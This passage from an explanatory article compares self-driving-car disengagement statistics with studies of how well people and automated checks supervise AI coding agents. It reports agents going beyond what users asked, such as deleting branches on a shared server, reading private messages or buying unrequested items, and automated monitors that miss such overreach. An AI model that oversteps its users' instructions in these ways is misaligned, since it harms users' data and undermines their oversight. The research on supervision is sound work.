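Leaving out deployment also left out most of Waymo's driving. Waymo counts about 91 million driverless miles in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area through the end of 2025. All companies together drove 3.3 million driverless test miles in California in 2023, according to The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024), and about 550,000 in 2024, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025).

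The last full year under the old rule ran from December 2024 to November 2025. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group critical of robotaxi companies, tallied figures for three companies that drove about half of that year's test miles. The table's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles* (2026), those for 2023 from The Robot Report, and those for 2020 from Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021).

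| Company and year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2020 | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 |
| Waymo, 2023 | 3,669,962 | 212 | 17,311 |
| Waymo, 2025 | 3,346,708 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox, 2020 | 102,521 | 63 | 1,627 |
| Zoox, 2023 | 710,409 | 4 | 177,602 |
| Zoox, 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro, 2020 | 55,370 | 11 | 5,034 |
| Nuro, 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |
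| Nuro, 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Cruise, 2020 | 770,049 | 27 | 28,520 |
| Cruise, 2023 | 583,624 | 0 | No events |

The 2023 rows include only miles with a safety driver on board. Adding Waymo's 1.19 million driverless test miles would raise its figure for that year from 17,311 to about 22,900, with no change in how the cars drove.

### Why Waymo's figure got worse

Disengagement reports would have been a poor guide to whether Waymo or Cruise was ready to run cars without a driver. Waymo's miles per disengagement fell by more than a third between 2020 and 2025, while the company built up a large driverless taxi service in two of California's biggest urban areas. Cruise reported no disengagements in 2023, the year California suspended its driverless permits.

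The number of disengagements depends heavily on how cautious the safety drivers are. A careful driver takes over at the first sign of trouble, which adds to the count even if the car would have handled the situation safely. A company can lower the count by telling its drivers to wait longer, but this makes testing more dangerous. Counts of how often people interrupt AI agents have the same weakness.

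Disengagement counts also depend on where a company tests. The Robot Report points out that some companies test on quiet public roads and run into fewer problems than those that test in busy city centres.

Suppose two companies test identical cars, which make a dangerous mistake once every 20,000 miles in the city centre and once every 100,000 miles in the suburbs. The first company tests in the centre with cautious drivers, who take over ten times for every dangerous mistake, so it reports 2,000 miles per disengagement. The second tests in the suburbs with more relaxed drivers, who take over twice for every dangerous mistake, so it reports 50,000 miles per disengagement, 25 times the first company's figure.

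Companies also disagreed about what they had to report. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 changes, describes the old rule as requiring companies to report any deactivation of autonomous mode, even a routine or precautionary one. But the definition companies used covered failures and takeovers needed for safety, so they had to judge which takeovers safety required. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements "a messy statistic" for this reason.

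Waymo made a similar complaint about the 2020 reports. It said its tests covered different vehicles, software, places and objectives, so the rate "simply can't be predictive of real world performance" (quoted in Crowe). Waymo had the best figure of any company that year, so it was not objecting to a measure that made it look bad, as companies often do.

Chance has a larger effect on the rate when there are few disengagements. Zoox's miles per disengagement fell by two-thirds between 2023 and 2025. But it had only four disengagements in 2023, so its underlying rate that year could plausibly have been anywhere from one per 69,000 miles to one per 650,000. For 2025, the range is one per 39,000 miles to one per 99,000. The ranges overlap, so the cars may have changed much less than the reported figures did.

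### What would the car have done?

Companies can check whether a takeover was necessary by simulating what would have happened without it. Suppose a safety driver brakes as the car approaches a cyclist. Engineers load the sensor recording into a simulator, remove the driver's braking and let the software drive on from that moment. The recording can't show how the cyclist would have reacted to a car that kept going, so engineers have to model the cyclist's behaviour. They can repeat the run with a cyclist who swerves, stops or rides straight on, and count how often the car hits the cyclist.

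The result helps to turn takeovers into an estimate of how the car would do alone:

*Crashes per mile without a driver = takeovers per mile × share of takeovers that prevented a crash*

Waymo reported one takeover every 19,234 miles in 2025. If every takeover had prevented a crash, its cars would crash without them about 26 times as often as human drivers, who have a police-reported crash about every 500,000 miles. That is hard to believe given the injury record Waymo claims for its driverless cars, so most of the takeovers probably did not prevent a crash. If 5% did, the cars would crash once every 385,000 miles on their own, somewhat more often than people do. If 1% did, they would crash once every 1.9 million miles, about a quarter as often as people.

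So whether the car looks ready depends on a share that outsiders can't check. The company that builds the simulator also wants to remove the driver, and a small error in how simulated cyclists behave could move the share from 1% to 5%. The formula also assumes that safety drivers catch every dangerous mistake, but the Tempe crash showed that they don't.

Some companies used simulation to decide which takeovers to report. According to The Robot Report, when a simulation showed that the car would have responded properly, some companies reported the takeover and others might leave it out. If a company has already left out harmless takeovers, multiplying its count by the share of all takeovers that prevented a crash would adjust for the harmless ones twice and make the car look too safe.

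### What California counts now

The California DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules abolished disengagement reporting because, the DMV said, the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". People who commented on the draft had also complained that companies were spending effort on reporting routine events.

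California DMV's *Order to Adopt* replaces the single count with several narrower ones:

- **System failures.** Companies must report each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably. They must do so whatever a simulation predicts would have happened.
- **Hard braking.** During testing, companies must report when a car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s (about 11 km/h), on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more.
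- **Immobilisations.** Companies must report when a driverless car gets stuck and needs human help to move. They must say how long it stood there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on railway tracks.

Monthly reports began on 26 August and the first quarterly ones were due by 30 September, according to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). A few months of data are too little to establish a trend, but the new rules already fill a large gap by covering Waymo's commercial fleet. Companies with deployment permits must now report their miles, crashes and immobilisations, so there would be a detailed public record of how a blackout like the one in San Francisco in December 2025 affected their cars.

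The new rules should also produce some evidence on people on call. A company that sells Level 3 cars in California must report each time it learns that a user took over because of a system failure. These reports would come from real roads, where users may have gone weeks without a takeover request. But Mercedes has dropped Drive Pilot from its updated cars, so there may be few Level 3 cars to report on.

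The hard-braking count is the most objective of these measures because it comes directly from the car's motion. It still needs interpretation, since a car should brake hard if a child runs into the road. Companies have more room to disagree about what counts as a system failure. If a sensor breaks and the driver takes over, the company clearly has to report it. But if the sensors work and the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, the company has to decide whether that counts as a malfunction. Companies that disagreed about what a disengagement was could disagree about this too.

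### How many miles without a death are enough?

Counting crashes is one way to avoid judging takeovers. A car that has driven a long way without a crash is probably safe, and statistics can be used to estimate an upper limit on its crash rate.

If crashes happen independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is *e^(−rn)*. This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. A car with a higher rate would therefore have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record, which gives a simple rule:

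*Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) = 3 ÷ miles driven without an event*

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this rule to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. They took the American rate for human drivers as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death.

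Tesla's taxis had driven close to two million miles without a safety monitor by the end of September 2026. If a fleet covers that distance without a death, the rule gives a highest plausible rate of 150 deaths per 100 million miles, about 138 times the human rate. Human drivers would have a 98% chance of driving that far without killing anyone, so a clean record over that distance is unremarkable.

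Two million miles are much more informative about common events. The table uses the estimates of human crash rates cited earlier from EVXL and, for airbags, from Tesla.

| Event | Human drivers have one about every | Event-free miles needed to show a car is no worse | Number expected from human drivers in 2 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 92 million miles | 275 million | 0.02 |
| Crash that sets off an airbag | 760,000 miles | 2.3 million | 2.6 |
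| Police-reported crash | 500,000 miles | 1.5 million | 4 |
| Any collision, reported or not | 200,000 miles | 600,000 | 10 |

A company can therefore learn quickly whether its cars have too many minor collisions. But a low rate of minor collisions doesn't guarantee a low rate of deaths, because a car that rarely hits anything in traffic could still drive into a flooded road.

The 275 million figure assumes that no one dies during those miles. If one person does, the company needs about 435 million miles to support the same conclusion. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, it would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Waymo's fleet would need 42 years to drive that far at four million miles a week.

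Waymo passed 220 million driverless miles in March 2026 and, at that pace, would have reached 275 million by about July. The mileage alone doesn't mean it has passed the test. The calculation allows no deaths, and somebody has to decide whether to count one caused by a speeding driver who hits a stationary robotaxi. It also assumes that one unchanging car drove all the miles on average American roads, but Waymo has updated its software many times and its cars have mostly stayed off motorways.

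### What Waymo's crash record adds

Waymo publishes its own comparison of its driverless cars' crashes per mile with a benchmark for human drivers in the areas where it operates. It counts every crash its cars are in, whoever was at fault. Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that the company claims its cars have 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. The comparison covered 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025.

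This is much better evidence than a disengagement rate because the cars had no driver, so nobody has to guess what they would have done without one. Moderate errors in the human benchmark also wouldn't erase a 92% reduction. If the true human rate were half of Waymo's estimate, its cars would still have 84% fewer such crashes.

The critics mainly question how much anyone can conclude from the data. Hawkins reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. In a Bloomberg article, *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026), the journalist David Zipper answered in the headline that we don't know. He has a strong case on deaths. At the average American rate, human drivers would cause about 1.9 deaths in 170.7 million miles, with a 16% chance of causing none. Even if Waymo's cars caused no deaths over that distance, it wouldn't show that they kill fewer people than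 human drivers do.

The miles also come from only four cities: Phoenix (40%), San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. None of them has winters like those in Denver, where Waymo opened to the public in September 2026. Waymo's trouble with motorway construction zones also became acute after the period these figures cover. An excellent average doesn't rule out a serious weakness in a setting where the cars have driven little.

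A company can't build a crash record of this kind until it removes its safety drivers, so it has to use other evidence when it first decides that the cars are ready.

### Making the case before the driver leaves

California now requires a company to test a light vehicle for 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then for another 50,000 miles without one, before it can apply for a deployment permit. By the rule above, 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that the car probably crashes less than once every 17,000 miles. Its crash rate could still be 30 times the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers. Meeting the mileage requirement therefore doesn't show that a car is safe, though the testing can identify one that plainly doesn't work.

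The DMV therefore also asks for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. A safety case can cover events too rare to appear in test miles. To argue that its cars will not drive into floodwater, for example, a company could describe how they detect water, give results from closed-track tests and simulations, and explain which roads they avoid after heavy rain. A company that plans to go driverless must also state the average and maximum delay on the link to the remote assistants who help its cars, and explain how it tested that the cars can cope with the delay.

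A well-organised written case can still be wrong, because it depends on how well its writers identified what could go wrong. Waymo's cars entered floodwater and construction zones after years of careful testing. California doesn't hold companies to a single standard, because its DMV found that no overarching one exists. Companies submit a description of the case and don't have to hand over all the evidence behind it, which can be long and highly technical. The DMV can ask for more about particular incidents, but much of its first judgement depends on the company's own summary.

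### What takeovers are still good for

Takeovers happen far more often than crashes, so counting them can show a change in the software within weeks. Comparing versions works best when a company drives the same routes with each one, at similar times of day, and gives its safety drivers the same instructions. If takeovers then fall from 100 to 50 over the same distance, the software has almost certainly improved on those routes, but a fall from four to two could easily be luck.

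Nuro's record shows why those conditions matter. Its disengagements rose from 103 in 2024 to 244 in 2025, even though it drove a quarter fewer miles. The increase is too large to be chance, and Consumer Watchdog argues that the company isn't ready to supply Uber's robotaxis. But the totals don't show whether the software got worse or whether Nuro moved to a new vehicle or harder streets. If Nuro published its disengagements by route and software version, outsiders could tell which explanation was right.

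It also matters whether the safety driver or the system ended the automated driving. In 2023, safety drivers initiated 191 of Waymo's 212 disengagements, and the system initiated the other 21. In Apple's test cars, the system initiated 803 of 3,194. When the system hands over control, it has at least detected a problem, and a driverless car might instead stop and request remote assistance. When the driver has to step in, the car may not have detected anything wrong. Those cases are the most worrying for a company preparing to remove its drivers, although some will be false alarms by a nervous driver.

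Tesla's customers generate far more of this information than any test fleet, but California doesn't collect it. Volunteers have tried to fill the gap by logging their drives online and calculating miles per intervention. These logs can show a marked change after a software update, particularly if the same people keep driving the same commute. They are a poor guide to the average car, because people who log their drives are probably more enthusiastic than most owners and may drive in different places. They also learn where the system works badly, and the figure improves if they switch it off before those spots. Each volunteer decides what counts as a serious intervention, just as each company in California did.

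Disengagement logs are at least meant to measure how often the car needs its driver. Tesla's own crash comparison measures how often the car and driver together fail to prevent a crash, so an attentive driver can keep the crash rate low even if the car is far from ready to drive alone.

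## How well do people supervise AI agents?

Nobody knows how often drivers of Level 2 cars miss a situation that requires them to intervene, partly because researchers can't plant dangers on a public road. But they can test an AI agent's user by slipping a harmful request in among the ordinary ones and seeing whether the user approves it.

### A permission prompt in a coding session

Suppose the developer with the faulty online shop uses Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, and has it ask before it edits files or runs commands. The agent reads the code without asking, then shows the command for running the tests and waits for approval. The developer approves it, then approves an edit, the installation of a missing package and another test run. Forty prompts later, the agent shows a prompt that looks much like the others. It asks to delete some temporary files, but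 the command would also delete the folder of customer orders.

The developer has time to read the prompt but also wants the shop fixed, and every prompt delays the fix. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer said that prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

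Even a careful reader may learn little from a permission prompt, because it usually shows a command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review played a part in 105. The user had let the agent act without asking in 80 of these, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with some reports involving both problems.

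According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate for prompts at 93%. These approval rates don't show that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless. Measuring attention requires knowing which commands were dangerous.

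### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Approving the prompt caused no damage because only its text had changed.

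The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic's automated check, in which a separate model reviews the agent's proposed actions, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic reports the totals and the cases where the testers and the check disagreed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
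| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers added very little to the check. They caught six of the 116 commands it let through. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, but someone would have had to answer every prompt.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop looks like the decline in attention that vigilance researchers describe, but the two rates come from different people because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

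But the decline explains only a small part of the failure. When the dangerous command came early, testers still missed it five times out of six. Like the safety driver in Tempe, most of them probably weren't paying close attention in the first place.

This 86.4% miss rate is worse than the illustrative 50% used earlier for drivers. If an agent proposes a dangerous command once in every 1,000 prompts, a person who catches 13.6% of such commands will let one through about every 1,160 prompts. The automated check would let one through about every 9,100.

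The experiment may be a poor measure of how well developers protect their own work. Anthropic sells Claude Code and was explaining why it had made the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. Someone who has spent a month on a project has much more reason to read a delete command. The danger was also artificial. When a real agent does something harmful, it is usually for a reason connected to the task, which could make the command easier to question or harder to spot.

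The 89% may also overstate how well the check works, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic's earlier article reported that a version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic wrote that the check was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes systems.

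A check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command, so false alarms matter too. The earlier version blocked only 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. The company therefore has good evidence that its check is better than a developer who clicks through in a hurry, but the experiment can't show whether it is better than one who reads every command.

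### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied sessions from real use in May and June 2026. Its safety system had flagged these sessions for review, and they came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A harm grade of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on.

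Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of grade 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% for sessions using the automated check. These sessions came from real projects, but the comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose which mode to work in. Developers may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic recommends for important changes to production systems. Those sessions could then contain more serious harm even if the developers reviewed every command carefully.

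The percentages also leave out sessions that the safety system did not flag. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones, for example, serious unrequested harm would appear in at least 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all automated ones, which would reverse the order of the two modes. Anthropic's article doesn't give the share of sessions flagged in each mode.

Some of the harm under manual approval may have come from actions that users were never asked to approve. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code. The automated mode does not apply these broad rules. The difference between 6.3% and 2.4% may therefore be partly due to commands that users had exempted from review.

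### When people catch more

Independent experiments have found much better supervision than Anthropic did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

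The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1% of those the task required. They spent only about eight seconds on each prompt. The unrequested action they allowed most often was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Excluding that call, they blocked 68% of unrequested actions.

Better prompts can also help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless unless the user knows what the agent did earlier. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a prompt that shows only this last step gives the user no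 reason to refuse.

The experiment divided 80 volunteers into four groups of 20 and gave each group a different kind of prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
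| Details, original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect seemed to help further, but the groups were small. Compared with the plain log, the adjusted difference could be anything from 20 percentage points fewer forbidden approvals to 4 points more. Participants who saw either of the two fullest prompts took at least twice as long over each decision as those who saw the short description, and they found the work more demanding.

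Participants in these two studies may have done better than Anthropic's testers partly because problems were so common. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were forbidden, as were more than a third in Yan's, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Finding problems often gives people a reason to keep looking, which fits the research on complacency. But the experiments also used different people, tasks and prompts, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of rarity. If rarity is the main reason, the Anthropic testers' lower figure is closer to how well people would supervise a good agent, which seldom does anything dangerous.

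### Checking the code but not the commands

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers may approve commands quickly because they intend to check the finished code. That check can miss harmful commands, since a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

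Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This may be because they used agents more, which gave them more chances to hear of incidents and to tire of approval prompts.

Developers' accounts of their own habits are more favourable than the results of Anthropic's experiment. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do, a high overall approval rate could hide sensible decisions about which requests to check closely.

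Reviewing finished code is also harder than it may seem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent produced code that passed the tests provided but had a hidden fault. In one, the code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's bill. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

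Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases. They did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 cases but produced evidence that exposed the fault in only 35, and in five of those they didn't recognise what the evidence meant. Many reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. Dhanorkar (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.

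Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the fault. Of the 43 participants' solutions that still contained the fault, 34 came with a confidence rating of four or five out of five. Programming skill was a better guide. The six beginners fixed 17% of the faults and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though both groups were small. Experience with agents made no measurable difference.

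After learning how they had done on the first three tasks, participants fixed 51.4% of faults, up from 27.8%. They checked about as often but understood the evidence better. Some of the improvement may be due to practice, but it suggests that people can learn to review an agent's work if someone tells them what they missed. Developers rarely get such prompt feedback, because a fault they overlook may not cause trouble for months.

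A visible failure also seemed to restore attention, but only briefly. Participants fixed half of the hidden faults that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had failed its tests. When one successful task came in between, they fixed only one of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is more a reason to run a larger study than a reliable estimate.

### Why do users reject plans so much more often?

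A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent will do, before the agent has done much work. The developer usually has an opinion about how to repair the shop, and a bad plan leads to a bad repair, so reading the plan helps them get the repair they want as well as supervise the agent. Reading a command to delete temporary files only helps with supervision, and nearly always turns out to have been unnecessary.

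Plans also give users more to disagree with than single requests do. Suppose a plan combines 16 actions, and a user has a 3% chance of objecting to each one, the rate at which Claude Code's users reject single requests. If the objections were independent, the user would reject 39% of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶). Real objections aren't independent, and 16 is only an illustration, but the calculation shows that the same level of attention could produce both of Anthropic's figures. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so a 39% rejection rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

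Some evidence suggests that reviewing plans prevents problematic actions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites in four ways. The agents took fewer problematic actions when supervision centred on a plan, but people supervising this way were not correspondingly better at stopping such an action once it became visible.

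Some dangers appear only when the agent carries out the plan. Anthropic describes a case in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of the code. The agent started deleting branches from the shared server, although the user may have wanted to remove only the copies on their own machine. A user could carefully read a plan that included the words "clean up old branches" and still approve it.

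### Would fewer prompts restore attention?

If attention is limited, a reviewer who sees fewer requests may catch more of the dangerous ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer who tires with each request and found that sending more requests can make an agent less safe. Turan assumed this fatigue and didn't measure it in people.

Anthropic's experiment suggests that shorter sessions alone would help little. Even if every tester had stopped after the early prompts, they would have caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands. In Yan's study, a model automatically approved eight of the 18 actions for 44 participants and showed them the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. These participants blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, slightly less than people who saw all 18 prompts. But 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so cutting the number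 would have relieved little fatigue.

Yan also had another 35 participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This cut the average number of prompts to 10.9, but participants blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when the assistant asked. They felt about as much in control as the other groups did. The experiment can't explain why they were more permissive, but it shows that an "ask" rule gives little protection if the user then approves the request.

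The timing of checks may matter as well as their number. Salerno and colleagues report that 48 participants in an experiment by Zhou and colleagues (*When Should Users Check?*, 2025) preferred confirming an agent's progress at points during a task to checking everything at the end. This preference doesn't establish that people catch more errors that way. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026) tested a display that helped people find errors in an agent's work faster, but according to Hossain and colleagues it also increased their false confidence.

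The most promising way to use fewer prompts is to ask people only about decisions where they have information the machine lacks, and to tell them what is at stake. Claude Code's automated check already moves the user partway from constant supervision to being on call. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session it returns to manual approval. Users have more reason to read the prompts they do see, since most routine requests no longer reach them. But they depend on the check to detect danger, as a Level 3 driver depends on the car, and if it misses a dangerous action they may never see a prompt.

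## When does an AI agent save more time than its supervision costs?

A developer who hands a task to an agent still has to explain it, check the result and deal with any failure. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 38% of developers said they work without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the task themselves. If most tasks were like this, supervised agents would have little commercial future.

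### A one-hour task

Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 5 minutes on instructions and 20 minutes reviewing the result. If the review finds a failure, the developer throws the agent's work away and does the task by hand.

*Minutes saved with review = 60 − 5 − 20 − (chance of failure × 60)*

If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, redoing failures takes 12 minutes per task on average, and the developer saves 23 minutes. At 90% success, the developer saves 29 minutes. The developer breaks even at a success rate of about 42%, so even a fairly unreliable agent can be worth supervising.

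A developer who skips the review gets 20 minutes back but lets every failure through:

*Minutes saved without review = 60 − 5 − (chance of failure × cost of an undetected failure)*

At 90% success, this comes to 55 minutes minus a tenth of the time lost to an undetected failure. Skipping the review therefore saves more time only if such a failure wastes less than 260 minutes.

| Success rate | Average time redoing failures | Saving with review | Skipping review pays if an undetected failure costs less than |
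|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24 minutes | 11 minutes | 110 minutes |
| 80% | 12 minutes | 23 minutes | 160 minutes |
| 90% | 6 minutes | 29 minutes | 260 minutes |
| 95% | 3 minutes | 32 minutes | 460 minutes |
| 99% | 36 seconds | 34 minutes | 2,060 minutes (34 hours) |

When the agent succeeds 60% of the time, the developer spends more time redoing failures than reviewing. At 99%, review takes up nearly four-fifths of the time the developer spends on the task. Even a perfect agent would save only 35 minutes unless the review got shorter, so developers will be more tempted to stop reviewing as agents improve.

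Whether the developer can safely stop reviewing depends on how much time a failure would take to fix. If the agent gets the colour of a button wrong on the online shop, fixing it might take 90 minutes in all, and reviewing wouldn't save time overall at any success rate in the table. If a faulty change breaks the checkout and ten people each spend an eight-hour day on repairs, the failure takes up 4,800 minutes. The developer should then keep reviewing until the agent succeeds about 99.6% of the time.

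An undetected failure may lose the employer more time than it loses the developer. Suppose the agent succeeds on 90% of tasks, and each undetected failure loses the company 1,000 minutes but the developer only 100. A developer who skips the review then saves an average of 45 minutes per task instead of 29, while the company loses 45. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses this conflict mathematically and shows that workers can rationally check less than is good for their employer, even if they are not careless and do not overestimate the AI.

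### What if the review misses failures?

Reviewers miss many failures, though the model so far assumes they catch every one. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed only 39% of the hidden faults in an agent's code.

If review catches 40% of failures and the agent succeeds 90% of the time, reviewing is never the best choice in this example. The developer does better to skip review when an undetected failure loses them less than 550 minutes, and to do the task by hand when it loses them more. If review catches 51% of failures, about the rate participants reached after feedback, it is the best choice when an undetected failure loses the developer between roughly 450 and 650 minutes. Perfect review is the best choice whenever the loss is above 260 minutes.

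In this model, supervised work can disappear because people review badly, even if the agent is quite good. Huang and colleagues found similar jumps in their more general model, where a tiny difference in how well a worker verifies results can switch the best choice among manual work, checked delegation and unchecked delegation.

Developers don't seem to weigh the stakes this carefully. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, from documentation to security. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while the kind of work explained only 2.1%. For most types of agent action, developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often than other developers did.

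The model also assumes that the developer's own work is faultless, which biases the comparison against the agent. So does the assumption that every failure loses a full hour, since a short correction may rescue the work. Two other simplifications favor the agent. The model leaves out the agent's price and treats a minute of review as no more tiring than a minute of programming.

### A company that doubled its output

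In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

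AI probably doesn't account for the whole increase. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimated that AI had raised a developer's output by about 50%. The gain was about 12% when a developer started using AI and grew with use. But developers chose when to start, and two other statistical methods put the average effect at only 14% to 18%, with wide margins of error. The company was also a favourable case, with many new projects and no limit on AI spending. In code dating from before 2022, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

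Review became the bottleneck, as the model predicts. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 in April 2026. On these percentages, the number with a reviewer's written comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. People did more careful reviewing in total, but it didn't grow as fast as the number of pull requests.

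Skipping human review does not seem to have harmed the company so far. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, which suggests that either automated review worked well or most changes were low-risk. But He and colleagues warn that their measures miss hidden defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or difficult to maintain over time. Some of the problems caused by skipping review may therefore appear years later.

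The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. If a developer's time costs $80 an hour, $19 is worth about 14 minutes, which would cancel about half of the 29-minute saving in the example.

### Much more code, slightly more software

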